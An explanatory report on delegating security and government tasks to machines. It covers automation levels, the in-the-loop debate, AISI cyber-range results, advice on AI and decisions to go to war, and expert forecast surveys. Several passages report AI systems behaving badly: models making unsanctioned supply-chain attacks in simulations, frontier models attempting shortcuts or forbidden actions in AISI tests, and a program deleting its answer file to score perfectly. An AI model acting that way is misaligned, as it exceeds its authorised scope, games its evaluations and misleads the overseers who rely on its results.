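# Limits on handing tasks from people to machines in security and government

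## What does it mean to hand a task to a machine?

Delegating a task to a machine means letting the machine carry out the task or make a decision while a person or an office remains answerable for the result. An army delegates when it lets software search drone video for vehicles, as does a welfare office when it lets a program work out what a claimant should receive. Engineers have long used the related word "automation". The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Delegation also requires someone to answer for the result, which this definition leaves out.

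Handing a task to a machine means giving it one separable piece of work, which is seldom a whole job. An imagery analyst, for example, spots vehicles, asks for the aircraft to make a second pass, and tells a commander when the picture is too poor to use. A machine can take over the spotting while the analyst continues to do the rest.

Disputes about delegation often conflate three questions: whether the machine can do the task, whether anyone may let it, and who is responsible for the outcome. Testing helps answer the first, law and policy settle the second, and the third depends on how an institution assigns blame and redress. Kroll, Michael and Thaw (2021), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between what is technologically possible, what the law permits and what policy prefers. They argue that an organisation can delegate authority but never responsibility,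 and that people remain responsible even where automation denies them a detailed view of events. They acknowledge that blaming an operator looks unreasonable if the system leaves only bad choices, so they require designers to build systems that leave people an ethical choice.

The speed camera is one example of how a task can change when it is handed to a machine. A camera with a fixed threshold fines a careful driver who is just over the limit but not a reckless one who is under it. A police officer might let off a driver who sped up to avoid a crash, but the camera has no such discretion. Handing the task to the camera removes this unwritten leniency, possibly without anyone having decided to do so.

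### How a machine comes to do a task

Early programmers wrote the rules themselves. Buchanan and Miller (2017), in *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, describe a simple spam filter that blocks any email whose subject line contains "cheap imported drugs". A spammer can get past it by writing "discounted imported drugs" instead. Machine learning replaces the written rule with patterns that a program extracts from examples. In the most common form, supervised learning, developers supply emails already labeled as spam or not spam, a model with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a formula that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The program starts with arbitrary parameters, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. Buchanan and Miller compare the model to a box with thousands of knobs, which training turns until the box makes as few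 mistakes as possible.

Other methods need no labelled answers. Unsupervised learning sorts data into clusters, which helps to find an unusual transaction among millions. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for actions that turn out well, such as moves that raise the score in a video game. Both methods, like supervised learning, can use a neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections.

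A trained program is still a rule, as Kroll and colleagues point out, because it maps each input to an output in a fixed way, although nobody wrote the rule down and it may be hard to state. This explains much of its usefulness, since a computer can apply a rule faster and on a larger scale than any staff could. It also explains a typical failure. For example, a program that learned to tell dog breeds apart will probably do badly on cats.

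A general-purpose language model is a large neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings or automatic checks of its answers, until it follows instructions usefully. It writes by producing one word or piece of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

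*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could still describe every AI system as narrow. It gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi but needed separate training for each game. A language model uses one set of parameters to translate, summarise, write code and sort letters from claimants, and the user changes the task by typing a different instruction. This makes delegation much easier, but it also lets an office hand over a task on which nobody has tested the system.

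An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools to do things like search a database, run code or send an email. The model outputs a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model produces the next command, perhaps for hundreds of steps. These commands can take effect before a person reviews them, unlike a summary, which a person reads before anything happens. For example, someone who tells an agent to "check this claim" may learn only afterwards that it wrote to the claimant's employer. That person has delegated both the goal and a series of smaller decisions that nobody listed in advance.

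Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps finishes without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real steps are not independent, since an agent that misreads a file at the start may get everything after it wrong. An agent that catches its own mistakes will do better than 37%.

### Levels of automation

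Delegation comes in degrees, and engineers have tried to number them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the deciding stage they give ten levels, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces. In paraphrase:

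1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
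10. It selects and acts with no regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its size on the list suggests, because an operator who is distracted and does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in what the person finds out, which has little to do with controlling the action but matters a great deal when someone has to answer for it later.

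A system can be more automated at one stage of a task than at another. A drone camera that follows a lorry by itself automates most of the information gathering, even if an analyst still interprets every frame and an officer makes every decision.

Scales of automation need not have ten levels. Gawron also reports a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris, and notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the aircraft to the autopilot and flight computer for hours. A more serious objection is that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", one of several listed in a critical article by the researcher Kaber, as described in the trade publication EE World. This objection is fair and limits the scale's use here. A level specifies who does what, but two agencies could run the same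 software at level 5 and have quite different rules about who is responsible when it goes wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military debates use a shorter scale. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The same terms apply to civilian systems, where an official may approve each decision, watch the decisions and be able to stop them, or have no part once the system is running. In the loop corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 5, on the loop to level 6, and out of the loop to levels 7 to 10, although an operator who learns of one action at level 7 may still have time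 to stop the next.

Descriptions of a person's place in the loop are useful, but they are not legal categories, though people often treat them as such. Outlook India, in a survey of the weapons debate, notes that they are not universally agreed legal classifications and that real control depends on design, deployment and whether an operator can intervene before the attack. In 2017, a UN expert group failed to agree on a single definition of autonomous weapons. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), describes three families of definition in use at the time. One is based on the loop, and the other two on the autonomy of the whole system or of its separate functions.

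Even terms that seem to match can be defined differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "out of the loop" with what the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons calls full autonomy, and "on the loop" with human-supervised weapons. But the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) observed. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it has no effect. The same weapon could therefore be classified differently depending on the document. The American requirement of "human judgment over the use of force" also does not amount to a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) states explicitly, so an official can promise such judgment without promising that a person will approve each strike.

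In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A *New York Times* investigation, relayed by Outlook India and based on wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board had then picked the exact target, apparently propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. If the account is right, a person chose the place and a machine chose the object, so whether a person was "in the loop" depends on which choice one regards as the decision. The political scientist Heather Roff, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, calls the phrase unhelpful and suspects it hinders thought about what is wrong with such systems. A person nearly always launches the weapon, so saying that someone is "in the loop" rules out very little without naming the person's task.

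### One decision, six tasks

Breaking a decision into parts and asking about each one is more precise. The table does this for a strike based on drone video and for a welfare claim.

| Task | Strike from drone video | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find an object in the footage | Notice a new claim or a change in income |
| Classify | Tell a missile launcher from a lorry | Sort the income as wages, gift or loan |
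| Assess against the law | Check that the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm not excessive | Check the facts against the conditions for the benefit |
| Authorise | Order the strike | Approve, refuse or demand repayment |
| Act | Release and guide the weapon | Pay, stop paying or send the demand |
| Account for it | Record, investigate, answer to superiors and courts | Give reasons, hear the appeal, correct the error |

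An office can hand over any one of these tasks and keep the others. Software can mark moving objects in the video while analysts do everything else. A program can calculate entitlement from facts that a caseworker has established, and the caseworker can then sign the decision. Or a caseworker can prepare the whole file and let the system approve small awards automatically. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that take over mainly the fifth task. According to Outlook India's summary, the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor then guides itself to it. Israel's armed forces describe nearly the reverse, with software cross-referencing intelligence at the start of the process while analysts identify targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Both are official accounts of how the systems are supposed to be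 used.

The two columns are harder to apply to the third row, weighing civilian harm. Classifying an object, the second row, is largely prediction, which means filling in missing information from data. Weighing civilian harm also takes judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, beyond identifying a target, an attacker is legally required to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A machine's good score at classifying objects is therefore not evidence that it can weigh civilian harm.

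None of the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues corresponds to accounting for the decision, which involves both recording and explaining it and being answerable for it. A machine can keep the log and even draft the letter of reasons, but being answerable stays with people by definition. Under the American position on weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes it, AI may process intelligence and recommend targets, while human beings retain full responsibility for lethal decisions. That responsibility means little without the log, so Kroll and colleagues ask for systems whose actions an overseer can trace well enough to determine what led to them and whether someone tampered with them.

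The tasks can be separated, but they still affect one another. An officer who authorises strikes chooses among the objects that the detection software has marked, and never sees the ones it missed. If she also tends to accept the software's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, then delegating the task in the first row also shifts part of the task in the fourth to the machine, even if the organisation chart does not show it.

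### Why delegate at all

Soldiers and network defenders most readily give speed as the reason to hand tasks to machines, and in some cases that argument is hard to rebut. Kroll and colleagues cite the mass compromise of Microsoft Exchange email servers, in which attackers indiscriminately breached tens of thousands of targets. Even response teams with automated help could not keep up. But responding to the incidents still took a great deal of human judgment, which is evidence against full delegation.

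Scale is another reason to hand a task to a machine. A program can search threat reports from thousands of sources for traces of one group of attackers, while no agency could hire enough people to do the same. Without a machine, a benefits office with a backlog may make decisions months late. Cost is also a reason, because processing one more image or claim costs very little once the system exists. The money goes instead to testing and to the exceptions that people must still handle.

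Machines also suit work that demands constant attention to rare events. According to Kroll and colleagues, handing over repetitive, high-vigilance tasks can free people for strategic thinking, provided the design does not overload them in some new way.

Jamming gives armed forces another reason to delegate tasks to machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), advocates expect autonomous weapons to keep operating where communications are poor or absent, which a remotely piloted aircraft may be unable to do. But losing a communications link justifies delegating only the tasks that depend on it, and whether choosing the target is one of them varies with the mission. For example, a drone that loses its satellite signal can navigate by camera and still attack only a target that an operator selected and approved.

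People also make errors. They tire, and they treat similar cases differently from one afternoon to the next. According to Gawron's review of aviation research, the critical problems are workload and fatigue in systems without automation, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill in fully automated ones. She also cites a 1990 review by Kjellen and colleagues, who found that automation in factories tends to make accidents less frequent but more severe. Some of their explanations, such as the build-up of energy in large plants, don't apply to offices, but office automation can produce the same pattern for a different reason. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets her own files wrong, while a program with the same error gets every matching claim in the country wrong by the next morning.

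## What have policy-makers been told machines can and cannot do?

Officials who decide whether to hand a task to a machine seldom build the machine, so they rely on other people's accounts of what it can do. Two American guides for these officials, from 2017 and 2018, described what machines could do before general-purpose language models came into wide use. Both contain claims specific enough to check against the systems of 2026.

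### Two early guides

Buchanan and Miller wrote the 2017 guide for readers without technical training. They took their rough test of what was ready for automation from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher formerly at Google and the Chinese company Baidu. Ng's rule was that a machine could probably do, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Buchanan and Miller added that machines improve much faster at some tasks than at others, and that these differences do not match what people consider difficult. For example, programs at the time were far better at recognising parts of images than at relating words to concepts, and they learned badly from small amounts of data.

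On war, they described radio jamming as ready for change. Armed forces had traditionally studied an opponent's technology slowly and then worked out how to jam it, whereas a machine-learning system could scan the radio spectrum, predict the opponent's next move and adjust the jammer immediately. They thought machines were already faster and better than people in some forms of anti-aircraft defence. They recognised that speed was an argument for automation, but wanted governments to consider the ethics and effects first. That is sensible, but it leaves open which decisions military planners should reserve for people if doing so means losing.

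In a more modest kind of delegation, police in Santa Cruz, California, used an algorithm to pick the fifteen 150-by-150-metre squares of the city with the highest risk of crime at a given time. Officers treated the prediction as one of many factors in choosing where to patrol. Burglaries fell by 14% after the department adopted the system, but without a comparison, this doesn't show that the algorithm caused the fall. New York's older CompStat programme, which also used data to direct policing, gave some officers a reason to manipulate the numbers and to put measured results ahead of their communities' needs.

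Hospitals had begun to predict which patients would develop sepsis or return after discharge, but difficulty sharing data limited progress. Although the share of American hospitals with electronic records rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, their systems could hardly exchange records, so researchers struggled to study patients from more than one hospital.

Buchanan and Miller treated bias and lack of explanation as connected problems. A British medical school's admissions program learned from the past decisions of a biased board and screened out qualified women and minority applicants. Such a program can be very accurate at reproducing the board's decisions and still be unfair. The bias is hard to find because users see a prediction but not what produced it. Researchers who built a tool for explaining predictions showed this with a program meant to tell huskies from wolves, which had learned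 to label any picture with snow in the background as a wolf. Buchanan and Miller urged governments to look for bias in algorithms already in use, share useful data, and encourage research on privacy, security and explanation.

### Three conditions and four government tasks

In a 2018 guide for national security officials, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded that machine learning "can sometimes yield" performance at or above the human level when a task meets three conditions. The task must have a clear measure of better performance, a sufficiently bounded set of options, and training data or a way to generate it artificially.

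Much of the evidence for this came from games. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go without human examples. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Go meets the conditions completely because it has a winner, a fixed set of legal moves and a simulator that needs little computing power, but government work rarely meets them completely. The table applies the conditions to four tasks.

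| Task | Clear measure of success? | Bounded options? | Data, real or simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting satellite images | Yes, where analysts agree on the labels | Yes, a fixed list of categories | Plenty for common objects, little for new ones |
| Detecting network intrusions | Partly, since missed intrusions never enter the score | Partly, since attackers invent new methods | Plenty of normal traffic, few real attacks |
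| Judging an adversary's intent | Seldom | No | Few crises, each different |
| Deciding to use force | No agreed measure | No | Few cases, and no record of the alternative |

Sorting satellite images is the task most like a game, because an agency can compare a program's labels with those of trained analysts and can simulate pictures of objects it has seldom photographed. But the rarest objects may matter most. A new missile launcher appears in few photographs or none, and a simulated picture of it is only as accurate as someone's guess about its shape.

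CNAS listed anomaly detection among the things AI does well. A program learns the routine behaviour of a network and flags departures from it, so it can catch malicious software whose signature nobody has yet recorded. But an unusual event may not be an attack, and defenders can confirm only the intrusions that somebody eventually finds. Attacks are easier to score, because an attempt to steal a particular password either works or fails. A simulated network can also supply as many attempts as a developer will pay for. The three conditions suggest that machines will learn to break into networks more readily than they learn to recognise every break-in.

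An adversary's intent is hidden, and the adversary may be trying to mislead. Analysts can make some predictions that they can score, such as whether troops will cross a border within a week. But people can disagree for decades about why the troops moved and what would make them withdraw. Simulation helps little here, because whoever builds the simulator must first assume how the adversary thinks.

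A decision to use force meets none of the conditions. Leaders can attack, threaten, negotiate, wait, or do something nobody has yet proposed, and no one can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Even people who agree on every forecast may disagree about how many deaths an aim can justify, so there is no single score for a machine to maximize.

Language models have made the conditions a worse guide to what a machine can attempt. A model will write a fluent assessment of an adversary's intent on request, even though nobody trained it on a scored version of that task. An office can still rely on the conditions to judge whether it can check that the assessment is right.

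### The weaknesses of 2018, checked against 2026

CNAS also listed the ways AI systems go wrong. The systems were narrow, brittle when conditions changed, and hard to predict or explain. Designers could give them badly specified goals or biased data, users could misunderstand them, and adversaries could manipulate them. Several systems could also interact in ways nobody intended.

The first item, narrowness, is now largely out of date. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into through a long chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that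 in April 2026 Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, became the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

Progress after that was quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10. Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access.

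AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

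These are general-purpose language models, so the result bears on narrowness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave them only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier of the two models also leads in software engineering, science and professional work. That is a developer's claim about its own product, but the single-purpose systems that CNAS described could not have met even a much weaker version of it.

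The Zero Energy result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no human or AI team responded to the attack, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, although they still had no login credentials. However, AISI treats the result as a minimum, and larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve it. These limits leave much doubt about what the models could do to a well-defended organisation, but less about whether their abilities are narrow, since a system with one narrow skill could not have done this work even on an easy network. Part of the 2018 complaint still holds, as AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly while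 easily completing others that people find hard.

AI systems are still brittle, by which CNAS meant that they could perform very well and then fail suddenly when their surroundings changed. Language models handle far more varied inputs than the image classifiers of 2018, but good results in one setting still do not guarantee good results in another. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

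CNAS illustrated unpredictability with the case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012 a fault led the firm's trading algorithms to make 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes. The $460 million loss wiped the firm out. The algorithms were simple by the standards of 2018, so the case shows that a system can surprise its owners without machine learning or much complexity. The problem persists in more capable systems. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

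Badly specified goals produce two kinds of failure. A system can reach its goal but do damage on the way, as when a program told to keep malicious software off a network locks out the staff because they often let it in. It can also meet the goal as written but not as intended, as when the same program takes a computer offline. CNAS collected real examples of this second kind from research, including a program that deleted the file of correct answers used to mark it and so received a perfect score. Similar failures still happen. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five leading models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

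A language model can write out reasons for its answer, which an image classifier of 2018 could not, but those reasons are also output from the system and may not match what produced the answer. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 set of policy briefs from the Australian National University, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis write that even developers find the outputs of such models hard to explain. An institution that reviews a decision afterwards therefore cannot audit every step that led to it.

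Bias persists too, partly because the data remain unrepresentative. CNAS worried in 2018 that a bias might stay hidden until combat, because armed forces cannot realistically simulate war. In a brief for Erskine's report, Sarah Logan writes that language models learn mainly from online text, in which English dominates, and that intelligence agencies cannot easily inspect the training data of models they buy. An analyst studying a country whose officials write little online, and not in English, has reason to trust such a model less.

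Interactions between systems may have become a larger worry, because agents now take actions that other agents respond to. CNAS gave the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. In financial markets the same kind of spiral causes sudden crashes, and exchanges respond with automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend trading. Opposing armed forces have no equivalent of an exchange that could suspend their systems. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who also wrote for Erskine's report, counts unintended interaction between two states' systems among the errors that could lead to a wrongful use of force. She suggests that Australia and its intelligence allies test how their systems behave together, both as partners and as opponents.

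The last two items on the list concern people, who may misunderstand a system or deliberately manipulate it. CNAS blamed the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 on a breakdown between the pilots and a complex automated system whose signals they failed to understand. It feared more such failures in security work, where people seldom design the systems they use. Two engineers in the Australian project, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, report that people still commonly misunderstand or exaggerate what AI tools do. Manipulation also remains a problem. By 2018, researchers had made a classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and Deeks now warns of states corrupting the data that a rival's system learns from.

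CNAS expected governments to use AI despite weaknesses like these. It argued that they had kept using computer networks after serious thefts of data and would find AI similarly attractive.

### Advice on the decision to go to war

Erskine's report deals with the hardest of the four tasks in the table, deciding to use force. It came out of a 2022–2025 project funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Researchers from fields including law, engineering, philosophy and mathematics met at two workshops, in June 2023 and July 2024, and then discussed their draft recommendations with nine senior officials. The report contains 19 short briefs by different people, who do not all agree. Most of the briefs rest on argument, historical cases or thought experiments, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. One exception is a survey experiment by Paul Lushenko, an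 American army officer and researcher, on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He found that they generally trust AI, and trust it more when its use is non-lethal, precise and under human oversight.

The briefs cover AI used for automated self-defence, in which a system responds to an attack by itself, and for decision support, in which a system advises leaders who then decide. Erskine and the Harvard scholar Steven Miller group the dangers into four. AI may displace human judgement and so upset deterrence or escalate a conflict by accident. Leaders may accept its outputs without question. Its opacity may undermine the legitimacy, at home and abroad, of a decision to go to war. AI may also disrupt the organisations and chains of command through which such decisions pass.

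Erskine's own brief identifies two more specific risks for leaders who take advice from a machine. They may feel that the system shares or bears responsibility, although it can do neither. They may also treat its output as settling a legal question that is still open. Suppose a system puts the chance of an imminent attack at 80%. The figure looks precise, but whether the threat justifies striking first depends on contested readings of the law and on alternatives that the figure leaves out. Both errors would make war look more permissible than it is. Erskine recommends teaching leaders that such outputs are guesses from data, designing the systems so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents, and stating explicitly that responsibility stays with political and military leaders.

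The contributors disagree about how much to hand over to machines. Davis would prohibit automating decisions to use force and would give the central role to senior officers and intelligence specialists, because people with mainly technical skills cannot weigh what the information means. Deeks argues that states should be hesitant to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. Her reason is partly political, since an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Her test works well for sorting satellite images, where an agency can measure the error rates of both people and machines. It gives little guidance on whether to go to war, because nobody knows how accurately people make that decision.

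Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make the most hopeful case. They argue that in a nuclear crisis, a system that searches historical and current data could help leaders notice that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders. But as the table suggests, such a system would have few past crises to learn from. Wheeler and Holmes see it as an aid to direct contact between leaders, which builds a kind of trust that data analysis cannot. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear politics, would let AI contribute to early warning but restrict what leaders use the warnings for. He would prioritise tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres and verifying arms control agreements.

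The contributors also disagree about speed. Neil Renic, a researcher on military ethics, wants to keep some slack in the process so that people can improvise when events do not fit the system's assumptions. Osonde Osoba supports governance programmes for military AI but says a slow one might weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. Both points can be right in different cases. A state under missile attack has minutes to respond, while a state considering an intervention abroad usually has weeks and gains little by saving a few hours.

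British government advice in 2026 has concentrated on a more immediate problem, defending ordinary networks. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. In April AISI recommended basic measures such as regular security updates, strict access controls and full logging. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, told them to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports.

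Defenders can delegate work to the same kind of model. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several of these models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

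## When do experts expect machines to outperform people, task by task?

A government that signs a ten-year contract for claims software, or stops training imagery analysts, is making a prediction about what machines will do years from now. Test results from 2026 cannot show whether that prediction is right, so officials and journalists often turn to surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series. It has asked researchers four times, in nearly the same words, when machines will be able to perform particular tasks, every task, and every occupation.

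### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 responded. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061 and in every occupation by 2136. A second survey, in the summer of 2022, drew 738 responses from people who had published at the same conferences. The date for every task moved one year earlier, to 2060, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later, to 2164.

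*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the third survey, which took place in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. The survey expanded from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 answers. The forecast date for machines to outperform people at every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but in this survey it came forward by thirteen years, to 2047. The larger pool does not explain the jump, because respondents from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

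AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Both forecast dates moved earlier again. But respondents answered more than a year before any model finished one of AISI's cyber ranges, so even the newest survey predates the systems officials are now deciding about.

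| Survey | Answers | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

### What counts as outperforming people

The column for every task refers to what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as in "being accepted as a jury member", and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The column for every occupation refers to the full automation of labour, which has almost the same definition, with "occupation" in place of "task", and the same two instructions.

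These instructions exclude most of the limits on delegation in government. A program that weighed evidence more accurately than twelve citizens and cost less would count as outperforming a jury, even in a country whose constitution guarantees trial by jury. A program that decided benefit appeals better than a tribunal would also count, whether or not claimants had a right to a human hearing. Respondents were estimating how well machines could do the work, so 2042 is not their forecast of when any ministry will allow machines to do it.

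For single tasks the test is looser. AI Impacts asked when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to, at any cost. Some of these forecasts are hard to check because nobody has to have built the system, so an observer has to guess what a laboratory could have done in a year. A task can also be feasible in this sense long before a county welfare office can buy a product that does it.

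### How the answers become one date

Newspapers tend to report 2047 or 2042 as the year in which experts expect machines to overtake people. The calculation behind these dates is more roundabout. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, which can have a long tail of late dates. This gives every respondent i a probability F_i(t) that the milestone arrives by year t. The researchers then average the n curves:

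F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It can differ from the median respondent's date, and it can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents thought a milestone 90% likely by 2040 and the other half thought it 10% likely, the average for 2040 would be 50%.

In 2023 the averaged forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but individual forecasts ranged far more widely. Grace and colleagues warn against reading the narrow confidence band around the average as a sign that respondents had come to agree. The band is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, which makes the estimate of the average more precise.

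The form of the question affects the forecasts about as much as anything that happened in AI between the surveys. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the milestone was to arrive within each. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the difference comes from the wording. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same pattern.

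An adviser could therefore cite the same survey to tell a minister that experts expect machines to surpass people around 2040, 2057 or 2116. Opinion still shifted between 2022 and 2023, despite the wording effect. Even the slower half of the 2023 respondents expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about every task but far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

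### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In all four surveys, the date by which researchers expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people differs by more than half a century from the date they give for every occupation. An occupation seems to be either a large task or a bundle of small ones, so it is hard to see what could keep machines that can do this for every task from doing the same for every occupation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect society to have machines that are better at everything and then do almost nothing with them for several generations, including two in which the machines do the AI research.

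Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the researchers still had no clear explanation after the 2024 survey. They do note that the two sets of questions differed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations. Those who thought of a priest or a head of government may also have forgotten the instruction to ignore the advantages of being human.

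The averages also come mostly from different people. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 respondents answered the question about every task, and only 774 answered the one about every occupation. More than half of the people whose answers produced the 2047 date therefore never gave a date for occupations. Few respondents, if any, had to notice that the two answers conflict.

An imagery analyst's tasks include noticing that a request makes no sense and persuading a commander to wait. Under the survey's definition, a machine would have to do these better too. Researchers may still think of such work as something an occupation contains beyond its tasks.

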